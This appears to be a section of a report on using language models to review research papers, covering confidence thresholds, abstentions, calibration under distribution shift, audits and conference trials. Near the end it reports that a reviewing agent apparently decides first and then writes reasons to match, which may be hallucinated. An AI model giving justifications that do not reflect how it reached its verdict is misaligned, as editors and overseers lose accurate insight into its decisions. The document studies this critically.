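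Swapping the order takes only one extra run and is a sensible first check, but it sorts the pairs into two groups. For a finer score, an operator could use the token probability of the answer. This should be practical with Mule and colleagues' best model, which, like PaperScorer, answers with a single label and no reasoning. It is an open question how well that probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, since both 77% figures measure accuracy without a threshold.

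The trained model got 71% of the pairs right when the two ideas' results were about one standard deviation apart and 86% when they were about two apart, so an informative confidence score should be lower for the close pairs. GPT-5 did no better on the wider pairs, getting 61% of them right compared with 62% of the close ones.

The two 77% figures come from different tests. In the earlier study, the model had to judge ideas newer than its training data. Mule and colleagues kept their test ideas out of training but drew them from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, their small model got 45.7% right and GPT-5 got 46.0%, so the small model no longer had an advantage. On pairs like those in the earlier study, it got 63.4% right, and a version trained to reason got 67.5%. GPT-4.1,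 with a search tool but no special training, got 51.4%.

### Newer models

A forecast is useful if it saves somebody from running an experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, points out that a researcher who can predict a result can save the computing budget for experiments with uncertain outcomes. If the model abstains, the researcher runs the experiment. By Chow's rule, if a wrong forecast costs ten times as much as the experiment, the forecast should replace the experiment only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

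The newest models on Sehwag and colleagues' SciPredict leaderboard date from December 2025. SciPredict scores correlated at .46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert-level questions, so progress on general tests may carry over only partly to SciPredict.

More recent work has concentrated on forecasts about AI systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) asked Claude to estimate an AI system's accuracy on a benchmark, given the system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50–89% of the differences in accuracy between systems. All the systems and benchmarks predated Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff, so the model might have known some of the results, although the prompt contained none.

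A trial for a forecasting competition at NeurIPS 2026 is better evidence, because the benchmarks were hidden. The task was to give the probability that a system would answer a particular question correctly. Forecasts made without any graded answers had a Brier score of roughly .20, about a fifth lower than the .25 from always guessing 50%. Shan and colleagues also estimate that Claude's forecast of a system's accuracy is about as informative as four to eight graded answers. This is useful but modest, since a test of eight questions has a standard error of 18 percentage points when a system's true accuracy is 50%.

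Newer models did worse against a stronger baseline. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the first part of a run's score curve and forecast how the best score would change. Across eight sources of runs, neither model reliably beat the simplest forecast, that the best score would stay the same, and nor did LC-PFN, a model built to extend such curves. The margins of error were wide, and the language models beat the simple forecast on two sources. But they kept forecasting gains when progress had stopped. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of the run as well as the curve increased its error by 27%.

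The choice of baseline explains some of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results. It is easy to beat a guess based on the average of hundreds of unrelated benchmarks, but the last score in a run is a harder baseline because it already provides most of the available information about the next score. An operator who wants to release forecasts in place of experiments should compare them with the best simple guess for the same cases, and make a separate comparison for the confident forecasts.

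### The replication contest

Teams in the Center for Open Science's contest used automated systems to estimate the probability that each published claim would replicate in a new sample of data. The contest allowed any automated method, so the results are not specifically about language models.

The contest ran for three rounds in 2025 and 2026. The table covers each team's best model. Its last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts replicated than the fifth with the lowest.

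| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat .25 | High group minus low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

In the first round, claims replicated about half of the time whether a system gave them a probability of 20% or 80%. The organisers then released the outcomes, and teams could train on them for the second round. Both calibration and resolution improved in that round. About 78% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 33% of those with the lowest.

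These figures also show how a threshold would have performed. Suppose a system releases a verdict of "will replicate" for the top fifth and "will not replicate" for the bottom fifth, and abstains on the rest, giving 40% coverage. About 52% of its verdicts would have been right in the first round, barely better than chance, about 72% in the second, and about 66% in the third.

In the third round, 61% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest. The systems could still rank claims, though less well than before. According to the Center for Open Science, poorer calibration may have lowered the scores more than the weaker ranking did. Claims that the systems rated very likely to replicate replicated much less often than the forecasts implied.

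One likely reason is that the base rate changed. Claims had replicated 52% and 55% of the time in the first two rounds, and teams may have expected the same again. A team that gave every claim the earlier average of about 53.5% would have scored .254 in the third round, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The third-round claims also came from a replication project on health behaviour, while the earlier ones came from a programme that covered the social and behavioural sciences.

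Chance may also have played a part. A forecaster that gives every claim a probability of either 70% or 30% and is right 70% of the time in the long run has an expected Brier score of .21. On 41 claims, it would still score worse than .25 about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time on 130 claims. All the teams forecast the same 41 claims, so an unlucky set could have worsened many teams' scores at once. However, picking each team's best model after the outcomes are known makes every round look somewhat better than it was.

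COS wants models to score consistently below .20 before it considers automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research. A calibrated forecaster that gives every claim a probability of either 72% or 28% would score just above that. To meet the target, a system would therefore have to be right about nearly three-quarters of all claims, or be much surer about some claims than others and usually right about those.

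## When papers, venues or models change

In the last round of the replication contest, the claims came from a new field, fewer of them replicated, and forecasts that had worked one round earlier got worse. Any threshold can fail this way, because an operator sets it on past cases and applies it to new ones. A difference between the past and new cases is called distribution shift. Some shifts are easy to correct for, while others require a new model.

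### What can change

Write $x$ for a paper and $z$ for its outcome. The probability of meeting a given paper with a given outcome factors in two ways:

$$P(x, z) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z) = P(x)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The base rate $P(z)$ can change, for example when a conference accepts 25% of submissions instead of 31%. The mix of papers $P(x)$ can change, for example when a conference starts to attract more theory. The chance that a given paper is accepted, $P(z \mid x)$, can also change from one year to the next.

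A change in the base rate is the easiest change to handle. If accepted papers still look like those accepted before, the operator only has to put the new rate into the correction described in the section on probabilities.

A new mix of papers can upset calibration because most scores match the reviewer's accuracy only on average across papers. Suppose verdicts with a score of .80 are right 90% of the time on experimental papers and 60% of the time on theory papers. If two-thirds of the papers are experimental, 80% of these verdicts are right. If two-thirds are theory papers, the figure drops to 70%. Recalibrating on the new mix lowers the score to .70, which is correct on average but still too high for theory papers and too low for experimental ones.

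When the link between a model's score and a paper's chance of acceptance changes, recalibration is enough only if the ranking of papers by that chance stays the same. If a conference becomes stricter with everyone, every paper's chance falls, and rescaling the scores can correct for that. If reviewers stop caring about something the model relies on, the model ranks papers wrongly and needs to be retrained.

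### Moving PaperScorer to other papers

Konan and colleagues tested their ICLR-trained image model on the arXiv collection and their arXiv-trained one on ICLR papers. All test sets were half accepted and half rejected, so the base rate stayed the same.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accepted papers recognised | Rejected papers recognised | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | ICLR | 69% | 67% | 68.3% | .736 |
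| ICLR | arXiv | 50% | 78% | 64.2% | .719 |
| arXiv | arXiv | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | .843 |
| arXiv | ICLR | 52% | 69% | 60.7% | .653 |

On the other collection, each model correctly identified only about half of the accepted papers. Konan and colleagues conclude that the models default to rejection when papers look unfamiliar.

They tried to fix this by retuning the cutoff between Accept and Reject on a small labelled sample from the new collection. This raised the share of accepted papers correctly identified to more than 88%, but lowered the share for rejected papers to below 40% and left accuracy unchanged. Even the best cutoff, chosen using the test labels, barely helped. They attribute this to the ranking of the papers, which stays the same wherever the cutoff is set.

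The AUCs support this most clearly for the arXiv-trained model, which ranked ICLR papers much worse than the ICLR-trained model did. The ICLR-trained model ranked arXiv papers almost as well as ICLR papers, but a model trained on the arXiv collection ranked the arXiv papers far better, so the ICLR-trained model had missed much of what could be learned from them. The bell-curve formula from the section on acceptance decisions gives a best possible accuracy of about 66% for the ICLR-trained model on arXiv and 61% for the arXiv-trained model on ICLR, so a better cutoff could have improved accuracy only slightly.

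The text version trained on ICLR may be an exception. It accepted only 18.5% of the arXiv papers, and its accuracy was 59.5%, while its AUC of .723 would allow an accuracy of about 66%. A new cutoff might recover some of that difference.

The two collections differ in several ways, including how Konan and colleagues obtained the papers and identified the rejections. To narrow down the cause, they ran the ICLR-trained model on just the ICLR papers in the arXiv collection, and it got 73.9% right. Accuracy shows no sign of a drop there, although with 105 papers the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The papers from other venues are therefore the more likely cause.

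The features associated with acceptance also differ between the collections. In the simple statistical model from the section on acceptance decisions, longer papers were more likely to be accepted in both, by almost the same amount. But papers in which a larger share of the years mentioned were recent, a rough sign of newer citations, were more likely to be accepted at ICLR and less likely on arXiv. Timing may explain part of this reversal, because the arXiv collection is not balanced by year.

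Pooled results can hide large differences between venues. The arXiv-trained image model was right on nearly 90% of papers from the conference AAAI, compared with 77.5% on average. An operator setting a threshold for a single venue should therefore measure accuracy there, since a threshold that works for the whole collection may be too strict or too lenient for that venue.

The transfer tests measured verdicts and rankings but not calibration or coverage, so they don't show how a 70% confidence threshold would have performed on the collection a model wasn't trained on. Without a threshold, the ICLR-trained model's Reject verdicts were right about 69% of the time on ICLR papers and 61% on arXiv papers.

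### From 2025 to 2026

A reviewer can also become less accurate on newer papers from the same conference. Konan and colleagues report that accuracy and AUC fell sharply from 2025 to 2026 papers for both PaperScorer and the models they compared it with. GPT-5.5, reading page images, was an exception, with accuracy rising from 61% on the 2025 ICLR papers to 65% on the 2026 ones. The table shows PaperScorer's accuracy on ICLR papers with and without 2026 papers in its training set.

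| Training papers | 2025, images | 2025, text | 2026, images | 2026, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 and 2025 | 68.1% | 68.3% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| The same years and 2026 | 70.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 63.7% |

Methods, benchmarks and ideas of what a strong paper looks like change every year. Konan and colleagues therefore argue that some recalibration is unavoidable once the training papers are more than a year old, and they expect operators to retrain regularly as new decisions come in.

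The table supports this only in part. Adding the 2026 papers raised the image version's accuracy by 3.9 points on 2026 papers and 2.8 points on 2025 papers, so most of the gain was not specific to the new year. The text version hardly improved on 2026 papers. After retraining, both versions still did 4 to 6 points worse on 2026 papers than on 2025 papers.

One reason may be that ICLR changed its process in 2026. The conference cut short the author response period, allowed no discussion between authors and reviewers, and did not let reviewers raise their scores. The average rating of accepted papers fell from 6.47 to 5.40, and the gap between accepted and rejected papers was the smallest in the data. Wen's rule for ICLR 2025, which accepted papers rated above 5.8, would have rejected a typical paper accepted in 2026. An operator could lower that cutoff, but retraining can't remove randomness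 from the decisions.

PaperScorer's main results come from a version trained on other 2026 papers than the ones in the test. An operator judging submissions to the next conference has no decisions from that conference to train on. The table shows that without 2026 papers to train on, the image model would have been right on 62.6% of that year's papers instead of 66.5%. For such an operator, the coverage and accuracy reported for a 70% threshold are also probably too high.

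*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how much reviews of the same paper repeat each other's criticisms. At ICLR, the overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Over the same period, the average number of problems that a third review raised and the other two had not fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Reviews that a detector flagged as written by language models overlapped more than unflagged ones. If models increasingly shape the human reviews, a language-model reviewer may become better at predicting decisions without becoming a better judge of research.

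### Replacing the model

An operator may also have to replace the model, for instance when a provider retires it. The old threshold then no longer applies, because models differ greatly in how readily they criticise a paper.

In Hamroun's October 2026 test on published articles, four models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. The most lenient model did so for 17.5% of articles, the strictest for 100%, and the other two for an average of 92.5%. If an operator set up a system with the most lenient model and then switched to any of the others, the system would go from criticizing a few articles to criticizing nearly all of them.

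All these articles had passed peer review, so the test can't show whether the harsh models would have rated weaker papers even lower. If they would have, a new cutoff could correct for the harshness. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws, and changing the cutoff could not help them notice the rest.

The model can matter more than the source of the papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) had models judge whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all articles in every journal. GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90% in six of the journals but 58% in a humanities journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases of clear errors, and both were too complex to settle.

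Better models also differ in how many errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A much longer prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but left GPT-5.5's about the same, so changing the prompt can affect a system's detection rate as much as changing the model.

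Detection also varied by field. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics and nearly 60% of those in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. But they used a different model to plant the errors in each field, so the machine-learning errors may have been easier to spot.

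### Confidence on unfamiliar papers

A threshold would offer some protection if a model's confidence fell whenever it reviewed an unfamiliar kind of paper. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it penalises confident mistakes only on the training papers.

The simple statistical model adds .47 to a paper's log-odds of acceptance at ICLR for each standard deviation of extra length (on a logarithmic scale). A paper four standard deviations longer than average gets +1.9, which is an 87% chance of acceptance if it is otherwise average. The unusual length makes the model more confident, even though the training data may have contained no such paper. A language model is far more complicated, but it can also base a confident verdict on a few familiar features of a strange paper.

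Models also don't reliably detect missing information. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that model reviewers described figures they never received. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A model that doesn't detect a gap has no basis for lowering its confidence.

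This is more likely to hurt unusual papers than to help them. PaperScorer tended to reject papers from the other collection, and a low acceptance rate also makes rejection more likely. As the section on probabilities showed, a low rate can lift a Reject verdict over the threshold even when the model has no evidence about the paper.

An original paper may also have strengths that the model can't assess. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024. Papers it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a leading finance journal within two years. This predictive power came entirely from its judgements of correctness and exposition. Its judgements of originality and significance didn't help predict publication, even when it was given a guide that stressed importance. The newer GPT-5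 showed the same pattern.

There is less evidence about confidence itself. Akella and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed high when ratings were wrong, but they did not compare familiar papers with unfamiliar ones. No one has measured whether PaperScorer's confidence falls on papers from a new venue, or how often its confident rejections of unusual papers are wrong. Until someone does, a high confidence score is weak grounds for rejecting a paper unlike those in the calibration set.

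### Authors who write for the model

Authors can also raise the model's scores by writing for it. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports this effect for 36% of 984 papers and connects it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

A coverage–accuracy curve measured on past papers doesn't describe submissions written in response to the system. Suppose 100 Accept verdicts cleared the threshold, and 85 of them were right. Authors then revise their papers to suit the model, and Accept verdicts on 30 more papers clear the threshold, but the conference accepts only 12 of those papers. The system now releases 130 Accept verdicts, of which 97 (75%) are right. An operator who watches only coverage might think the system has improved, because coverage has risen.

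Some revisions improve a paper, which then deserves its higher score. But when revisions change only the score, recalibrating the model's confidence is unfair to authors who never wrote for the model. In the example, recalibration would lower the confidence of all 130 verdicts to about 75%, although the verdicts on the original 100 papers are still right 85% of the time. Authors who did write for the model could also adapt their papers again.

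### Checks after deployment

The most direct check is an audit in which the operator compares a random sample of released verdicts with decisions by people who haven't seen the model's answers. If the system's rejections normally end the review, some rejected papers still have to go through full review, or the operator will never find the wrong rejections.

Small audits miss a lot. The table assumes an error rate that used to be 10%.

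| Verdicts audited | Raise an alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 10% | Chance of noticing a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 errors | 6% | 69% |
| 100 | 16 errors | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 errors | 4% | 99% |

As with setting the threshold, Accept and Reject verdicts need separate checks.

Outcomes can take months for a conference paper and years for a replication, so it is useful to monitor the scores in the meantime. The ICLR-trained image model gave an Accept to 51% of ICLR papers but only 35% of arXiv papers, which an operator could have noticed without knowing the decisions. However, accuracy can fall with little change in the share of Accepts. The arXiv-trained model gave an Accept to 46% of arXiv papers and 42% of ICLR papers, but its accuracy was 17 points lower on the ICLR papers.

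A new calibration set should come from the most recent papers with known outcomes. The operator should also test the system as it will be used, by setting the threshold on one year's papers and measuring accuracy on the next year's. A random split hides any change between years because both halves contain papers from the same years.

After changing models, the operator can test the new one on papers whose outcomes are already known, provided it didn't see those outcomes in training. Planting errors in very recent papers avoids the risk that it did, and gives results immediately. Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review copies without the planted errors, which helps avoid choosing a model that finds many errors only because it objects to everything. But planted errors may differ from the ones authors really make, and finding errors is only part of judging a paper.

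One way to detect unfamiliar input is to train a classifier to tell new papers from those in the calibration set. If it does no better than chance on papers it wasn't trained on, it has found no difference between the two groups. If it does better, the operator can withhold the model's verdicts on the new papers that look least like those in the calibration set, however confident the model is. This lowers coverage and sends unusual papers to human reviewers.

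Such a test uses only the papers, so it can't detect a change in how a conference judges them. When ICLR changed its review process in 2026, an operator would have needed decisions made under the new process to find out how the change affected the threshold.

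## What people do with the released and withheld cases

Whether a threshold helps depends on what people do with the released and withheld papers, and on who bears the consequences when a released verdict is wrong.

### Four uses

An author can ask for a verdict before submitting a paper. If the verdict is wrong, the author may spend weeks on a needless revision or submit too early. An abstention does little harm, because the author can still ask a colleague. But a general model's Accept may be uninformative without a tuned cutoff. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six older OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

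Authors often want comments more than a verdict, and a system can withhold doubtful comments too. *CMU Paper Reviewer* compares three public systems on 78 papers. The system it introduces made 4.7 comments per paper with a precision (the share of comments that hold up) of 95.5%. Stanford Agentic Reviewer made 11.1 comments per paper with a precision of 59.8%. The first system therefore gave about 4.5 sound comments and 0.2 unsound ones per paper, and the second gave about 6.6 sound comments and 4.5 unsound ones. An author with time to check every comment may get more from the longer list.

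When an editor uses verdicts to screen submissions, an author whose paper is wrongly rejected may lose months. If the model abstains, the paper needs an ordinary review. Editors who screen this way need only the Reject verdicts, since a paper with an Accept goes to reviewers anyway.

A verdict can also serve as a second opinion beside human reviews. In that role, it harms an author only if it sways someone, and an abstention creates no extra work. But some referees aren't allowed to ask for one. Lu and colleagues report that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while the publisher Elsevier bars them from uploading any part of a manuscript to AI tools.

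In automated research, a system may rank ideas and test only the highest-ranked ones. A wrong verdict either wastes computing on a bad idea or leaves a good one untested. The second error is hard to notice because untested ideas produce no results. If the reviewer abstains, the team has to run one experiment.

Ranking papers for a literature search needs no threshold, and errors matter less because a mistake only moves a paper down a list. Konan and colleagues combined PaperScorer's acceptance score with a measure of how well each paper matched a query. On 148 hard queries, this raised the share of sought-after papers in the top ten results by 8.7%.

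### A thousand submissions

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts 310. Without a threshold, a hypothetical language-model reviewer would give a verdict on every paper and be right on 72% of them. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it releases 400 verdicts, of which 85% are right. The withheld row counts the verdicts it would have given on the other 600 papers.

| Verdicts | Papers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
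|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Reject | 360 | 308 | 52 | 86% |
| Released, Accept | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Withheld | 600 | 380 | 220 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 72% |

If every paper normally gets three reviews, acting on the Reject verdicts alone saves 1,080 of 3,000 reviews. It also turns away 52 papers that the conference would have accepted, a sixth of its programme. The conference therefore makes one wrong rejection for about every 21 reviews saved, and by Chow's rule it should screen this way only if it would rather make one wrong rejection than do about 21 more reviews. The figure of 21 is an average over all the Reject verdicts, and a stricter threshold would save more reviews per wrong rejection.

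The 600 withheld papers are harder than average for the model, and probably for people too. The beta distribution that Konan and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS experiment allows a rough check. If a perfect forecaster released a verdict only when the outcome was at least 90% certain, two human committees would disagree on about 6% of the released papers and 38% of the withheld ones, compared with 23% overall. So removing a third of the papers removes less than a third of the difficult decisions. A conference might do better to assign some of the saved reviews to the papers that remain.

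### Extra reviews for borderline papers

Conferences often have more reviewers than they need to give each paper a minimum of three reviews. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (February 2026), Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues propose giving the spare reviews to papers that a model predicts are near the acceptance line. No verdicts from the model are released, and people make all the decisions without seeing its ranking.

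The ranking comes from comparisons of two papers at a time. If paper $i$ has strength $\theta_i$, the chance that the model prefers it to paper $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Epstein and colleagues had GPT-5-mini make 20,000 comparisons among 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, then chose the paper strengths that best fitted its answers. They marked the 30% of papers ranked closest to the acceptance line as borderline. Of these, 41% were also borderline according to the human scores and decisions, only somewhat better than the 30% expected from a random choice.

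The value of an extra review is harder to estimate. Epstein and colleagues removed one review at a time from papers with at least four, and used a simple statistical model to predict whether the decision would change. It changed 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others. With $N$ submissions, a share $s$ of them receiving an extra review, an overlap $\rho$ and a difference $\Delta$, the expected gain over random allocation is

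$$(\rho s - s^2)\,N\Delta$$

For 30,000 submissions and 9,000 extra reviews, the formula gives (.123 − .09) × 30,000 × .024, or about 24 better decisions. The 95% interval for $\Delta$ runs from .003 to .045, which alone gives a range of 3 to 45 decisions. The formula also counts every changed decision as an improvement, although an extra reviewer can be wrong, so the true gain is probably below 24.

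The cost is also low. Epstein and colleagues estimate $1,800 for the whole ranking with a bulk discount, or $75 per improved decision. If the model misjudges a paper, the only consequence is that the paper gets the usual number of reviews. The main alternative is to wait for the first human reviews and then add reviewers for papers with borderline scores. This uses better information but takes time, whereas the model can rank the papers while reviewers are still bidding for them.

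Epstein and colleagues defend using extra reviews for papers near the accept-or-reject line, where decisions are most sensitive to noise. Critics could object that the reviews would do more good in picking out the very best papers or giving weak ones more feedback, but Epstein and colleagues consider these separate goals. They accept that a model may be biased towards certain kinds of papers, but argue that the bias does less harm when it affects only the number of reviews.

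### An agent that sees the probability

A released verdict can also go to another model. Konan and colleagues had their Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent review 500 ICLR papers, of which 30% had been accepted. They then repeated the reviews with PaperScorer's verdict and confidence in the prompt. They instructed the agent to trust the verdict strongly when confidence was high and otherwise to rely on its own judgement.

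| Method | Decisions right |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.0% |
| PaperScorer alone | 69.6% |
| Agent with PaperScorer's probability | 70.6% |
| Rejecting every paper | 70.0% |

The agent improved by 7.6 points but finished only five papers ahead of PaperScorer and three ahead of a rule that rejects every paper. With 500 papers, leads this small are not evidence that the agent is better.

The gain came entirely from extra rejections. The agent switched from Accept to Reject on 68 papers and was right on 53. It switched from Reject to Accept on 40 papers and was right on 20, so these switches produced no net gain. The improvement was larger on 2025 papers (13 points) than on 2026 papers (4 points).

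PaperScorer gives no reasons for its verdicts. The agent writes a review along with its decision, but it gets only a verdict and a number from PaperScorer, not what led to them. Its review can therefore offer reasons for the same verdict but can't explain PaperScorer's score.

The agent's written reasons may not explain its decision. Konan and colleagues say the agent predicts the decision first and then writes a review to match, which they compare to the way people justify first impressions. They warn that reasons written afterwards can be hallucinated, and that a wrong starting probability can lead to very different comments.

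The reviews became slightly more like the human ones. GPT-5.5 graded the match from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.28 to 4.33. The match on the main weakness rose from 4.08 to 4.23, while the match on the paper's contribution fell by 0.09. This doesn't settle whether the agent's reasons determine its verdict, because an agent told to expect a rejection will look harder for weaknesses. A better test would be to give the agent false probabilities. If it defended the verdicts they imply just as fluently, its reasons would be justifications produced to fit the verdict.

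An editor can check each stated weakness against the paper. It is also safer to have the agent list the problems it finds before it sees the probability.

### Trials at AAAI and ICML

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, in which the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. They took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper.

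The organisers then ran a voluntary survey of authors and committee members. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had raised a concern that a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

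Biswas and colleagues did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better decisions. Every paper received one, so there was no comparison group.

ICML 2026 had a comparison group, but it was for testing a policy on reviewers' use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a ban with a permissive policy that let reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. The organisers randomly selected a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the ban.

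The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Average scores (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6) and reviewers' confidence (3.57 and 3.55 out of 5) were also almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use it did not allow. The policy still changed behaviour, since a detector classified 52% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% of the others. The result therefore suggests that limited assistance has little effect on decisions. It provides little evidence about what would happen if reviewers saw a model's verdict, because neither policy allowed them to ask for one.

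These habits also affect withheld cases. An operator may send a paper to a person because the model was unsure, and the person may then consult a similar model. At ICLR 2026, a detector labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Models tend to share errors (see the section on agreement), so a human review that relies on a similar model is a weaker check than it looks.

### Reactions to confidence and silence

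Neither trial showed reviewers a confidence score, so neither measured how a label such as "90% confident" affects their judgement. There is reason to expect some people to defer to it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites studies outside peer review in which people relied too heavily on AI advice. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. That does not by itself show over-reliance, and the revised reviews were more informative.

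Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of whether the advice helped. In the ICML survey, 57.2% of those who had used a language model said it made them more confident in their evaluations, and 3.8% said it made them less confident. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence and the quality of their reviews.

A conference could measure over-reliance by having reviewers record a verdict, showing a random half of them the model's verdict and confidence, and then asking everyone for a final answer. Counting changes to right answers separately from changes to wrong ones, as Konan and colleagues did for their agent, would show whether reviewers followed the model only when it was right. Wrong verdicts with high confidence matter most because they are the ones that pass the threshold.

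An abstention is also informative. In the example of 1,000 submissions, the released verdicts cover 84 of the papers that the conference would accept, which leaves 226 among the 600 withheld. A withheld paper therefore has a 38% chance of acceptance, compared with 31% for all papers, so a reviewer would be wrong to treat an abstention as a bad sign. The chance is higher because most confident verdicts are rejections.

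Reviewers who see only the withheld papers also need to know that the conference would accept a larger share of these than of all submissions. If they accept their usual 31%, they take 186 papers, 40 fewer than the conference would have accepted.

Epstein and colleagues face the same problem, since adding a fourth reviewer could reveal that the model considers a paper borderline. They suggest giving some of the extra reviews to randomly chosen papers as decoys. An operator who wants independent human judgements can also hide from reviewers whether the model abstained.

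### The dispute over automation

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They say automated reviewing must preserve the variety of expert views and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science.

To measure variety, one study compared human reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with new AI reviews of the same papers. The average similarity between reviews of the same paper was .88 for AI reviews and .81 for human reviews. The measure captures wording as well as content, so some of the difference may be style. But the difference was larger when the study compared only the weaknesses and questions, where reviewers make their substantive points.

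To test whether AI reviewers could be gamed, researchers asked a model to rewrite each paper without new experiments, at about $0.25 per paper. The reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts and models. The edits were mostly stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results did not support.

Baumann and colleagues found that average human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than average AI scores did, with AUCs of .82 and .71. Part of that gap may exist because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

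*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reported a very different result in October. It used 124 papers from a service that pays carefully chosen academics to review drafts before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without knowing which were human. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews.

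An AI judge may favour AI writing, so King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. This check and the editors' judgements give them strong evidence that the AI reviews were better. However, the evidence concerns single reviews, and they did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers or what would happen if whole fields switched to AI reviewing. Baumann and colleagues' objections are mainly about such a switch, so both groups can be right.

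King and Worthington's result matters most for the withheld cases. If an AI review is more accurate than a good human one, the person who takes over a withheld paper should probably have the AI review available. But the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper met a journal's standard, so the study doesn't test accept-or-reject verdicts or whether a model's confidence can identify the correct ones.

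Baumann and colleagues' conditions apply mainly to the released cases. Withheld papers still receive a variety of human views, but released papers lose that variety wherever a verdict replaces the reviewers. Gaming, described in the previous section, can also lift verdicts over the threshold. To measure this beforehand, an operator could have a model rewrite the calibration papers and count how many verdicts change or newly clear the threshold. If many do, no verdict should decide anything unless a human also reads the paper.

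More trials are under way. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned reviewers to work unassisted, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help, and area chairs rated the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, planned to show AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviewers.

### What to report with a verdict

Baumann and colleagues ask conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use. Anyone who receives a thresholded verdict needs a few more facts, shown here for the invented reviewer.

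| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | this conference's decision to accept or reject |
| Coverage | 40% of papers at a threshold of 75% |
| Accuracy of Reject verdicts | 86% (308 of 360) |
| Accuracy of Accept verdicts | 80% (32 of 40) |
| Date of calibration | March 2026, on papers submitted in 2025 |

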